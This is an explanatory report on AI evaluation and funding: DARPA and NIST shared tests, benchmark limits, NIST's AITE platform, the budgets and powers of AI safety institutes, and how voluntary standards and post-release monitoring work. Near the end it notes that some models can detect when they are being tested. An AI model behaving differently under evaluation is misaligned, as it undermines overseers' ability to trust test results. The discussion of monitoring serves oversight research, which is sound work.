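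A score on held-back data is also a reasonable estimate of how a system will do on new data, but only under certain conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka give a standard set: the test items are independent of the system, they are random samples from the same source as the new data, and there are enough of them. A system that transcribes held-back newspaper readings well should therefore do well on more newspaper readings, but its score is not evidence of how well it will transcribe speech with a baby crying in the background.

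The tests had effects the funders had not planned. Once researchers had training data and a scoring program, they could test a change whenever they liked, and people who had objected to two tests a year began testing their systems every hour. Groups without DARPA money also asked to take part, because they could learn what worked by attending the workshops.

### Speech recognition

The usual measure for speech is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's transcript with a human one and counts the differences:

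word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words in the human transcript

If someone says "the train leaves at nine" and the system writes "a train leaves nine", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of five, an error rate of 40 percent.

DARPA made the task harder as the systems improved. In the first tests, speakers read sentences aloud from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. Later tests used newspaper text read aloud, and then Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. In 1995 an IBM system got about 43 percent of the words in these conversations wrong. The IBM system that did best in a 2004 DARPA evaluation got 15.2 percent wrong. Microsoft reported error rates of 5.9 percent in 2016 and 5.1 percent in 2017, close to those of professional transcribers on the same material.

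These figures do not all come from the same recordings, so the fall from 43 to 5 percent is only approximate. DARPA also deserves only part of the credit for it. Companies paid for much of the later progress, which depended on neural networks and far more computing power, but they measured it on conversations NIST had selected for a test in 2000. The test was still useful many years after the campaign, although by then developers had had plenty of time to adapt their systems to it.

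Church and Hestness warn against concluding that the machines had become as good as people. Human transcribers often disagree for defensible reasons, and machines sometimes make mistakes that no person would, but the error rate counts both in the same way. Jack Godfrey, who had led the collection of Switchboard, told them of a large gap between systems' performance on standard tests and on the sponsors' real tasks.

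### Text retrieval, and what it was worth

NIST began its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 with DARPA's support. Each team gets the same documents and search topics, and its system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic. NIST described one task from around 2011 that used medical notes. A search for patients with a history of smoking had to find notes that mentioned "heavy tobacco use" and notes that mentioned an "occasional smoker".

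The two most important measures are *precision* and *recall*. Suppose 20 documents in the collection are relevant and a system returns 10, of which 6 are relevant. Its precision is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent, and its recall is 6 out of 20, or 30 percent. To calculate recall exactly, somebody would have to read the whole collection. NIST instead has people judge the documents near the top of the teams' lists and treats everything else as irrelevant. That makes the test affordable, but a later system gets no credit for relevant documents that all the earlier systems missed.

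The questions changed every year, so the winners' scores from different years are hard to compare. Researchers at Cornell University therefore kept each year's version of their search system and ran all the versions on the same questions. The system's scores roughly doubled over about the first six years.

NIST paid for a study of whether TREC had been worth the money. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) conducted the study, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, at the research institute RTI International. They surveyed retrieval researchers in companies and universities because, as NIST explained in the survey plan, these people could best tell whether TREC had affected their research or products. According to a passage that NIST quotes from the study, every dollar that NIST and its partners had invested returned at least $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits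 to retrieval researchers.

The amounts are small. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) estimated US public support for retrieval research at about $29 million over two decades. Even if all of that had gone to TREC, the return would be between $97 million and $147 million. By comparison, the 74 best-documented respondents in the study of the AES cipher reported $875 million.

The estimated return on TREC is probably of the right order of magnitude, but the evidence for it is weak. The respondents had received free test collections for years and had good reason to speak well of the program. The estimate also depends on their guesses about what they would have done without it. NIST chose the contractor, and the official who received the report, the economist Gregory Tassey, had argued in 2005 that industry underinvests in this type of technology. But the ratio counts only benefits to researchers. It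 leaves out search engine users, and even a very small improvement for all of them would be worth more than the program cost.

### Face recognition

Before the Defense Department started a face recognition program called FERET in 1993, few developers had tested their systems on a common set of photographs. Even fewer had kept training and test photographs separate, so nobody could make an informed comparison between systems, according to a passage about FERET that Raji and colleagues quote. NIST later took over the testing.

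A face recognition system can fail to recognize that two photographs show the same person (a false negative), or it can match photographs of two different people (a false positive). Developers can reduce one error by accepting more of the other, so testers hold the false positive rate constant and compare false negative rates. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, a system from 1993 missed 79 percent of true matches. The best systems missed 54 percent in 1997, 20 percent in 2002 and 1 percent in 2006. Some of that improvement came from sharper and better-lit photographs.

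For its later tests, NIST stopped sending out photographs. Developers now submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against government photographs they never see. In 2018, it tested 127 algorithms on a database of 26.6 million photographs. The best ones failed to find the right person in 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014, and NIST credited the improvement to neural networks. Submission is voluntary, but vendors have a commercial reason to take part because buyers read the rankings.

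In December 2019 NIST published results showing how 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers performed on different demographic groups, using about 18 million photographs of 8.5 million people. When the systems compared two photographs, many produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Women generally had more false positives than men. Differences in false negatives were much smaller.

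A false positive can let a stranger unlock someone's phone or make an innocent person a suspect in a police search. Some algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the faces a developer trains on affect these rates, although NIST did not investigate the cause. The gap in false positive rates between demographic groups also varied widely from one algorithm to another, so a careful buyer could choose one that treated people more equally.

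Two systems with the same overall accuracy could therefore affect people very differently. For most of the time since 1993, developers had competed mainly on overall accuracy, and that was what improved. NIST had no power to take the worst systems off the market. It could only publish the new numbers and let buyers, developers and legislators decide how to respond.

### What the tests cost the researchers

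Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, interviewed 26 language researchers about how their field had changed. Senior researchers remembered "patient money" from DARPA, which came with no required results. They judged a demonstration by whether a machine had ever done it before. One blamed the end of this funding on Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001 and wanted to see metrics every year. Before that, this researcher said, the agency had paid for crazy ideas that might turn into a breakthrough.

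Several people regretted that willingness to take risks had declined. An idea that did badly in its first evaluation had trouble getting funding, and they thought this had kept neural networks, now the most important method in AI, marginal until about 2011.

That is a serious charge, but the recollections of a small group can't establish it, and there are other explanations. Neural networks, for example, needed more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1990s. Shared tests also helped revive them. In 2012 a neural network won the annual contest on the ImageNet picture collection with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up, and many skeptics changed their minds. Other interviewees welcomed the tests because they thought numbers had helped the field drop methods that people liked for their elegance but that did not work very well.

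There is better evidence that the tests narrowed the field, partly because people noticed it early. By 1995, Cunningham and colleagues were complaining that the American approach tended to exclude novelty because everybody worked on the same tasks. In their specialty, extracting information from text, most teams were filling in templates, an exercise designed at the request of US intelligence agencies. The sponsor's needs also shaped translation research. The US government wanted to know what foreigners were saying, so it paid for translation into English, whereas a software company with customers abroad would have wanted translation from English.

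Tests were also expensive. The European Commission worked out what an equivalent of the American programs would cost and decided against comparative evaluation.

Evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later, according to Church and Hestness. Church had helped found a small workshop for data-driven research because he and his colleagues wanted "a seat at the table". He later said it succeeded so well that there was hardly room for anything else. He and Hestness still think the field is better off with evaluation than it was when rival schools argued, but they worry that reviewers now reward a better score even if no one can explain it.

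### When the score and the ability come apart

The early tests were deliberately narrow. If someone wanted recordings transcribed, the test measured how well a system transcribed them. Raji and colleagues argue that later benchmarks kept the format but lost this connection to a practical job. People treated ImageNet as a measure of general visual understanding and GLUE, a set of English-language exercises, as a measure of general language understanding. No finite set of tasks can represent either ability, and the benchmarks' makers had often picked tasks because the data was easy to get.

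Freiesleben and Zezulka are less pessimistic. They think a score can support a wider claim if somebody states the extra assumptions and finds evidence for them. To claim progress in recognizing images generally, for example, a researcher would have to show that systems that improve on ImageNet also improve on other collections of pictures. This is sound advice, but many announcements about AI don't follow it.

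Scores can also understate how well a system performs. Church and Hestness give the example of a picture of a hat in a collection that accepts only one label for each object. A system might reasonably answer "cap", "hat", "green hat" or "baseball cap", but three of these would count as wrong. Church and Hestness believe a system that scored about 50 percent on this collection was really doing better than that.

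People who make decisions seem to know that scores have limits. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to. Academics mostly found benchmarks good enough for tracking research. People in product development and policy often found them inadequate, and some built private tests closer to what they needed. They could decide against deploying a model because of a low score, but they needed more than a high score to deploy one.

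### Why testing an ability speeds it up

DARPA paid for shared tests to improve speech recognition. The tests helped by giving teams training data, so they didn't have to collect their own, and a quick, reliable score that showed which changes worked. Workshops spread the best methods, and a public ranking gave ambitious people something to win. Hardy and colleagues found that the mere existence of a benchmark can make a research subfield grow.

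Nobody knows how large the effect is. Computers became much faster over the same decades, and speech recognition would surely have improved without DARPA. Europe chose not to run its own comparative tests, but European teams entered the American ones, so Europe can't serve as even a rough experiment. Still, funders, participants and critics of shared tests all describe researchers working hard to raise the score, and it would be surprising if that made no difference.

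Faster progress in transcription or web search is a benefit, but in face recognition it depends on who is using the technology. A system that rarely misses a match is as useful to a secret police force as to an airport. NIST probably helped improve face recognition by measuring it fairly, and never had to decide whether the world needed it to be better.

The problem is worse for abilities that are mainly dangerous. If a government tested whether AI models could help someone make a nerve agent, and ran the test as DARPA would have, it would publish hundreds of worked examples, rank the models and invite the winners to explain their methods. This would help developers build models that are better at making nerve agents.

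No sensible agency would do that, and an agency can use some parts of the procedure without the others. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do needs the held-back questions and the scoring, but not the training data, the public ranking or the workshop. The tester can tell a developer that a model has crossed some threshold without listing the questions it got wrong, since that list would show anyone who wanted a more dangerous model what to work on. The drawback, as with any secret test, is that outsiders have less to check.

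Tests of a model's ability to advise on chemical weapons probably don't encourage developers to improve that ability, because they don't compete to make the best weapons adviser. Hacking tests are much more likely to do so, because the skill that breaks into a system also finds the flaws its owner needs to fix, and companies are happy to advertise it. Developers can also now train a model directly on any task that a computer can score, by rewarding it for each success. A public hacking benchmark with automatic scoring can therefore be used as training material almost unchanged, whereas a benchmark in the 1990s showed researchers where to direct their efforts.

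A government that pays for tests of dangerous abilities should therefore keep the questions private, and be even more careful with software that generates and scores new questions. The case for publishing is stronger for tests of protective abilities, such as spotting forged videos.

### NIST's new platform

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST announced in July 2026, belongs to the older tradition of testing AI in order to improve it. Its first tasks measure whether models can do useful work, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described it as focused on safety analysis. NIST's *FAQs* list faster innovation and more effective AI as the benefits to the public.

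In each of the first three tests, a model receives images and text and answers in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials for the first, which concerns quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons. The model looks at part of a chart of electrical measurements and gives probabilities for whether it shows one dot, two dots or none. A genetics test has 10,000 trials, in which the model looks at an image of a small region of the genome and decides whether software has correctly identified the variants there. The remaining test has 3,000 trials, in which the model sees three frames from a video and decides whether they show a public safety emergency.

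NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists one model, an unnamed open-source example from fall 2025. On the genetics test, its average error rate was 56 percent. This measure averages the rates of the two possible kinds of mistake, so the model did slightly worse than flipping a coin, which would score about 50 percent. On the quantum dot test, its mean squared error was 0.27. If NIST averages over the three probabilities and every chart has one definite answer, a model that always gave each possibility a one-third chance would score 0.22, which is better. These results leave plenty of room for improvement, which is desirable in a new test, but a single example model doesn't show how well the best models can do.

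Under the NIST (2026) road map, an outside data provider contributes a meaningful task and an original dataset that no one else can access. In return, the provider learns how leading models perform on its problem without running an evaluation itself, which a hospital or laboratory could find quite valuable. At first, NIST will choose providers based on how easy their tests are to add and how much difference those tests are likely to make.

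NIST treats both the test data and the submitted models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for material that is sensitive but not secret. NIST runs the models itself, so developers never receive the data. In DARPA's early tests, teams received the test recordings and ran their own systems. NIST posts the results of all submitted systems and names the organizations behind them, so a company that enters can't hide a poor score. The public leaderboard will also show the uncertainty around each score, which Church and Hestness found leaderboards rarely did.

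NIST plans to expand from three tests to on the order of hundreds, and to run them automatically. The pace depends on its capacity and on who volunteers. For now, it warns people not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, but it hopes many more tests may make some generalization possible.

A separate NIST program comes closer to using a shared test for protection. NIST scheduled a challenge for October 2026 on embedding and detecting watermarks in AI-generated images. These hidden marks let software recognize where a picture came from. Competition sped up progress in speech recognition, and the same effect makes publishing a weapons test a bad idea. If it also speeds up work on watermarks, the public would benefit.

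## Who funds AI evaluation today, and with what money and powers?

Government testing of advanced AI grew out of a British taskforce, for which the UK announced £100 million in April 2023 to study the most capable models. By November the UK had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute that month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical bodies inside government with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They spent most of their effort on evaluations, and also did research, wrote or promoted standards, and worked with companies and other governments.

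This design is attractive because a minister can create such an institute inside an existing department within months, without passing a new law or fighting the industry over one. Ministers can rename or redirect it just as easily. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* was enough to turn the US AI Safety Institute into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" center.

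The mandate of the American center, now called CAISSI, has since moved some way from the original model. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's staff still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. But they also assess foreign rivals' systems, work for US dominance of international standards, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments.

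### Britain

The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In its research plans, DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million for each of the following four years, to "maintain current operations". The department warned that its figures were a guide and that it might move money between programs.

The AI institute's budget falls by 9 percent to £60 million and then stays flat. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy what £56.5 million buys in 2026/27. The institute also has to keep replacing tests that have become too easy for new models, so maintaining its current operations would probably cost more each year. The same plans allocate £131 million in 2026/27 to the National Measurement System, the laboratories that maintain Britain's measurement standards, which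 is more than twice the institute's share.

The government then changed course. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on October 24, promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The Treasury did not say what period that sum would cover, although it described another item in the same package as £10 million per year. Spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the extra money would raise the institute's budget to £100 million a year, whereas spending it all in one year would triple the budget for that year only.

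The £120 million was part of an AI package that *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put at more than £700 million. The package also funds defenses against the hazards the institute tests for, including £165 million for biosecurity and £70 million for a center that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff, some from leading AI companies. It has a £66 million budget and priority access to public computers worth more than £1.5 billion. Companies let its staff test leading models before release and share some information about how they develop those models.

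### The United States

The American center, CAISI, is much smaller. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement science. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instruction to give CAISI "up to" $10 million.

Britain's £66 million is just under £1 per resident, while the US figure of $10 million is about 3 cents per resident. The gap in total effort is narrower because NIST's other AI researchers also work on measurement. CAISI also leads only the unclassified tests, so funding for any classified testing by the defense, energy and intelligence agencies would come from those agencies' budgets.

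The White House has asked to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST advisory committee. The $11 million is slightly above the $10 million ceiling, perhaps because the center also draws on other NIST funds. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and the House of Representatives' version would cut them to $725.4 million. NIST planned to protect its AI work from the cuts, but the center relies on colleagues elsewhere in the agency to help write guidelines and standards, so it could have fewer people to work with even if its own budget grows.

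It also has to wait to learn its budget. Congress finished the fiscal 2026 bill in January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year. Fiscal 2027 began on October 1, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still releasing funding bills on November 12. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The two chambers still have to agree on a final amount. This uncertainty is awkward for any agency, especially one trying to hire specialists whom AI companies also want.

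### The bill to put the center into law

Congress funds programs in two steps. An *authorization* creates or continues a program and often states how much money Congress may give it. An *appropriation* lets the agency spend money. If Congress authorized $20 million for a center and then appropriated $10 million, the center would have $10 million. NIST gets its money through an annual appropriations act. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) explains that this act covers the whole Commerce Department and several other agencies.

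Congress can also appropriate money for something it has never authorized by name, as it has for CAISI. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would give the center a basis in law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2032. But the whole section expires five years after it becomes law, so if the president signed it in December 2026, the center would lose that legal basis about two months into fiscal year 2032.

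The bill keeps the center's work voluntary. The director would make agreements with companies that want their systems tested for risks including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but would have no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority. The director could publish test results but would not have to. This discretion matters because officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings, according to June 2026 reports raised in a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

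The center could not publish information from a participating company without the company's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. The ban on regulatory use would encourage companies to be frank, but it would also prevent a state with binding rules from using some of the best available evidence about whether a company was breaking them.

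The bill lets the Commerce secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Fifteen hires would greatly expand a center that had around a dozen staff in October 2024, by Araujo and colleagues' count, but they would still be few people to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and foreign models.

On June 25 the committee approved the bill unanimously. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the bill's $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million a year and removing the limit on experts, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want the funding question to delay the bill.

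Leaving out the larger sum did not get the bill through quickly. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that is not law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Obernolte was also working with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan on a broader draft that would combine the center with safety provisions for advanced models and a ban on many state AI laws. Almost nobody on the committee objected to funding tests, but overriding state laws is much more contentious, and including both in one bill could delay the center.

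### Other governments

The table compares the American and British bodies with five other national institutes and the EU AI Office. The figures dated October 2024 come from Araujo and colleagues, and dashes mark missing data.

| Body | Budget | Staff | Legal basis and powers | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | £66m (2025/26); £60m a year planned (2026/27 to 2029/30); extra £120m, period not given (October 2026) | More than 100 technical staff (undated) | Part of a ministry; not a regulator (2023) | Before and after release, by agreement (undated) |
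| US: CAISSI | Up to $10m (fiscal 2026); $28m requested (fiscal 2027) | About a dozen (October 2024) | Center within NIST; bill to put it into law pending (September 2026) | Voluntary agreements (autumn 2026) |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Unclear (October 2024) | — | Government body; no regulatory powers (October 2024) | — |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50m (April 2024) | — | Similar to the first institutes (October 2024) | — |
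| Singapore: Digital Trust Centre | $37m to set up (2022); later funding unclear (October 2024) | — | Existing center that became the safety institute (May 2024) | — |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | — | — | Part of a state-funded research institute (November 2024); AI Basic Act provides for it (January 2026) | — |
| India: AI Safety Institute | — | — | Government program working through universities and other partners (January 2025) | — |
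| EU: AI Office | €46.5m to set up (October 2024) | — | Enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models (August 2026) | Can demand it (August 2026) |

The budget column mixes different kinds of sums. Singapore's $37 million, for example, set up a research center for digital trust two years before the government made it a safety institute, so it is a poor guide to what the country now spends on testing AI. When an institute has no clear budget or staff count, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is a working laboratory or a few officials who attend meetings.

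Araujo and colleagues thought that France, which had an AI evaluation center but put more emphasis on innovation, might start a second wave of institutes with broader aims. They suggested that this model would appeal to developing countries and cited India, where people were more interested in what AI could do for health, education and farming. The emphasis changed in the first wave as well, as the new names of the British and American institutes suggest.

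The EU AI Office does much of what the national institutes do. It has a unit for AI safety, evaluates general-purpose models and represents the EU at the institutes' meetings. But it is also a regulator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, which the office is part of, can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model and restrict the model's sale. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

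The office's set-up funding was smaller than the British institute's budget for a single year. A government can have strong legal powers without much ability to test models, or the reverse. An agency that can demand any model but lacks the staff to test it properly will learn less than a well-staffed institute that relies on voluntary access, at least while companies keep agreeing. If a company refuses, only the agency with legal powers can still demand the model.

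### Grants, prizes and public computers

Governments also pay outsiders to do some of the work. The British institute reports more than £15 million in grants. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with £5 million, offered up to £200,000 per project for research on topics such as safeguards against misuse and ways to control unreliable systems. The Alignment Project followed in July 2025 with grants of up to £1 million for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

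The Alignment Project's backers include Canada's institute and private companies, among them Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, so its grants are not all British public money. Sharing the cost eases the free-riding problem, because a government that starts a fund gives companies something to join. It also means that researchers may indirectly take money from developers whose models they study.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main public source of grants for university computer scientists. It received $8.75 billion for all fields in fiscal 2026, and AI safety research gets a very small part of its budget. One NSF program on safe learning systems awarded $10.9 million in 2023, with help from the charity Open Philanthropy.

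In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI in science, drawing on NSF, NASA and other agencies. The money is for research awards, datasets and facilities to help scientists use AI, for instance to find new materials (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). Some of the datasets might later make good tests, but it would be wrong to count the $5 billion as spending on evaluation.

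At the same hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, but he was not aware of the details. Researchers may not receive appropriated money that year, so a comparison based only on appropriations will overstate what they had to spend.

DARPA still uses shared tests. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used software, and the winning team received $4 million. Rewarding repairs as well as discoveries directed the competition toward defense. Another DARPA program, AI Quantified, funds mathematical work on when a test result justifies a guarantee about how a system will perform. Few companies have an obvious reason to fund this kind of measurement science.

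Researchers also need computing power, because a serious evaluation may run thousands of attempts at long tasks, or retrain a downloadable model to see what it can be made to do. The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, gives American academics and students access to computing power and data. Congress provided $30 million for the pilot in fiscal 2026, three times the maximum for CAISI. In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make the resource permanent. Obernolte, who sponsored that bill too, worried that advanced research would otherwise happen only in private at large companies.

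Publicly funded computing is probably one of the cheaper ways to increase the number of competent evaluators, because universities already pay the salaries of the academics who use it. It works best for models that anyone can download. Companies keep the most capable models on their own servers, so even academics with ample computing need the developer's permission to do much more with those models than an ordinary customer can.

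### Beside a developer's budget

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. The British institute's £66 million is about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At that pace, OpenAI would have spent the British institute's sum in less than two and a half days and the American center's $10 million in six and a half hours.

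This comparison has limited value because most of a developer's research budget pays for building models, which a tester doesn't have to do. A better comparison would be between the institutes' budgets and what OpenAI spends on testing for dangerous capabilities, which is a far smaller amount and not one that developers usually publish. The figure is also from early 2025 and covers only one company, so it can't represent the whole industry.

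Developers and public institutes compete directly for staff. A developer that spends $37 million a day can easily outbid a public institute for the few people who know how to test its models, so the House bill's limit of 15 specially paid experts matters more than it might seem. Computing costs are another problem. They rise as models become able to work on a task for days, because a fair test has to let them work that long, many times over.

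Developers can ease that problem by giving testers free use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab. That is more than three times what the AI Security Institute, the government's main testing body, was due to receive in 2026/27 before the October announcement, and more than the government had planned to spend on it over three years. However, the lab's job is to detect biological threats using AI, not to test the companies' models. Credits also cost a company less than their face value, because it charges more for the service than it spends to provide it.

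### The international network

Institutes with small budgets have good reason to share work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members renamed it in December 2025. The new name describes the work better and avoids the word "safety", which the US government had already dropped. The network cannot compel its members or AI companies to do anything.

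Its most useful activity is probably joint testing, in which several institutes run the same test on the same model and compare their results. In the first exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the scores. In 2025 a larger group tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Members ran some of these tests in several languages, because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may accept it in another. A single national institute would struggle to find enough fluent speakers to check this.

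The network drew on this experience in its guidance on automated evaluation. If other evaluators follow that guidance, a developer might one day run a test once and have several governments accept the result. This would save everyone involved money, but any mistake in the shared method would affect every member at once.

China is not a member of the international network. Araujo and colleagues described a separate Chinese AI Safety Network of several organizations, but it seemed to have little government involvement, and they found no public news of any activity. The House bill would let the American center exchange staff and information with similar institutes abroad, except in countries that US law treats as adversaries. The international network can therefore compare methods among friendly governments, but its members test Chinese models using whatever versions the developers release.

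Cooperation with the EU is delicate for a different reason. CAISSI is supposed to oppose foreign regulation that it considers burdensome, and one of its partners in the network enforces the EU's AI Act. The House bill bars American governments at every level from using a company's information to regulate it, but this ban does not mention foreign governments. If the center shared a company's test results with the EU, they might become evidence in a European case. Before agreeing to a test, a cautious company could therefore ask the center to promise not to share its results abroad.

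## How is a voluntary AI standard made, and how can it gain force?

A voluntary AI standard can start as guidance that a government agency writes or as a text that a committee negotiates in a private standards body. Neither binds developers when it is published. Some gain force later, when a buyer, an insurer or a legislature refers to them.

### Guidance from an agency

The best-known American guidance is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which Congress ordered in a January 2021 law. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wanted software to rank patients by urgency would make someone responsible for it (govern), work out whom a wrong ranking could hurt (map), find out how often the software errs and for which patients (measure), and decide whether to use it and with what checks (manage). The framework leaves the acceptable error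 rate up to the hospital, so the hospital could complete every step and still buy a poor product.

NIST began in July 2021 by asking the public what the framework should cover. It published a concept paper that December, a full draft in March 2022 and a second draft in August. By its own count, it received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organizations. It published the final text in January 2023, eighteen months after the first request. NIST worked faster in 2024, when it took a supplement on generative AI from draft to final text in three months to meet a presidential deadline.

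The agency decides what to do with each comment, but the White House can direct its decisions. In July 2025 the administration used its AI Action Plan to instruct NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

NIST's comment periods vary in length, as two of its current drafts show. NIST (2026) allowed 39 days, until December 18, for comments on a new edition of its vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, which focuses on attacks against agents. It allowed 90 days, until February 22, 2027, for comments on its draft on measuring uplift.

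### Consensus in an international committee

ISO and IEC are private international organizations whose members are national standards bodies, and they run a joint committee on AI called SC 42. A working group of experts drafts each standard, then the national members send written comments and vote. A country that loses an argument in the working group can raise it again in its comments. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

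ISO/IEC 22989, which defines the basic terms of AI, was one of SC 42's first projects. The committee first met in April 2018, and the standard came out more than four years later, in July 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, and the committee had to start on an amendment to cover generative AI. Lane expects AI standards to lag behind the market often, especially in generative AI. Delay is less of a problem for a standard that defines terms than for most others, since a term like "training data" still means what it meant in 2018.

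The longer process has advantages. World Trade Organization rules tell governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, and a foreign ministry can more easily adopt a text that dozens of countries have approved than one from an American agency. But an agency is the better place to write a document that has to be useful next year.

### Who pays for the experts' time

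The experts who write ISO standards are paid by their employers, not by ISO. Suppose an engineer gives one day a week to a committee for four years, or about 200 working days. A company with thousands of engineers could spare that time, but a patients' charity with five employees would lose most of a year of one person's work. So the firms that sell AI can easily fill committee seats, while the people affected by the standards mostly cannot. The firms also know the technology best, so it would be hard to write the standards without them.

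Public money changes this balance somewhat. Government scientists attend meetings on a public salary and have no product to sell. The European Union's StandICT.eu program gives grants to European specialists who take part in international work on digital standards. When NIST pays its own staff to write a draft, outsiders can influence the text by spending a few days reading and commenting on it instead of 200 days in meetings, although commenting doesn't give them a vote.

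However, governments have their own interests. Lane notes that they can use technical standards to keep out foreign products. NIST's February 2026 *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as one of the initiative's aims.

### Standards for agents

An AI agent that books a flight has to work with an airline's website, a bank and its owner's calendar. Each must be able to check whose agent it is and what it is allowed to do. If every company solves this in its own way, agents will work with some services and not others, just as Baltimore's hydrants fit some fire hoses and not others.

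The initiative has three parts. NIST will help industry develop standards for agents and promote American leadership in international standards bodies; support openly developed protocols that connect agents to other systems; and research agents' security and identity. It asked for public comments on security by March 9 and on identity by April 2, and planned meetings, starting in April, about barriers to using AI in particular industries. The work on identity was still at the level of principles that autumn, when *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST blog series, set some out.

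Companies will probably adopt these standards willingly, because an agent that nobody else's system accepts is hard to sell.

### Watching systems after release

Tests before release take place in a controlled setting, and some models can detect that they are being tested. Developers and their customers therefore also need to monitor how a system behaves in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report numbered AI 800-4, examines how well they can do this. For the report, the center reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in April and May 2025 with people from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

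The report sorts monitoring into six kinds, according to whether the system

- still does its job,
- runs without interruption,
- is clear and useful to the people who use it,
- resists attack and misuse,
- obeys the rules that apply to it, and
- is good for society at large.

People at the workshops spent a larger share of their comments on how humans and systems interact, while the papers covered security more. Rao and colleagues think human-system interaction may be underexplored, which seems right, because it is hard to study from outside a company that uses the system.

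The participants repeatedly asked for standards, and one complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Public databases of AI incidents use different criteria, so nobody can simply add up their counts. Companies that build on another firm's model can't inspect its inner workings, and the developer can't see how they use it. Staff use AI on personal accounts that their employer doesn't know about. The logs needed to determine what went wrong may contain private conversations, and even the times of an agent's actions could help identify its user.

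NIST AI 800-4 lists problems but gives no guidance on how to solve them. It was published about ten months after the last workshop. If NIST had started on guidance the month the report came out, and taken as long as it did on the risk framework, the final text would arrive in September 2027. Staff departures may partly explain the delay, since four of the report's eight authors had left NIST by the time it was published.

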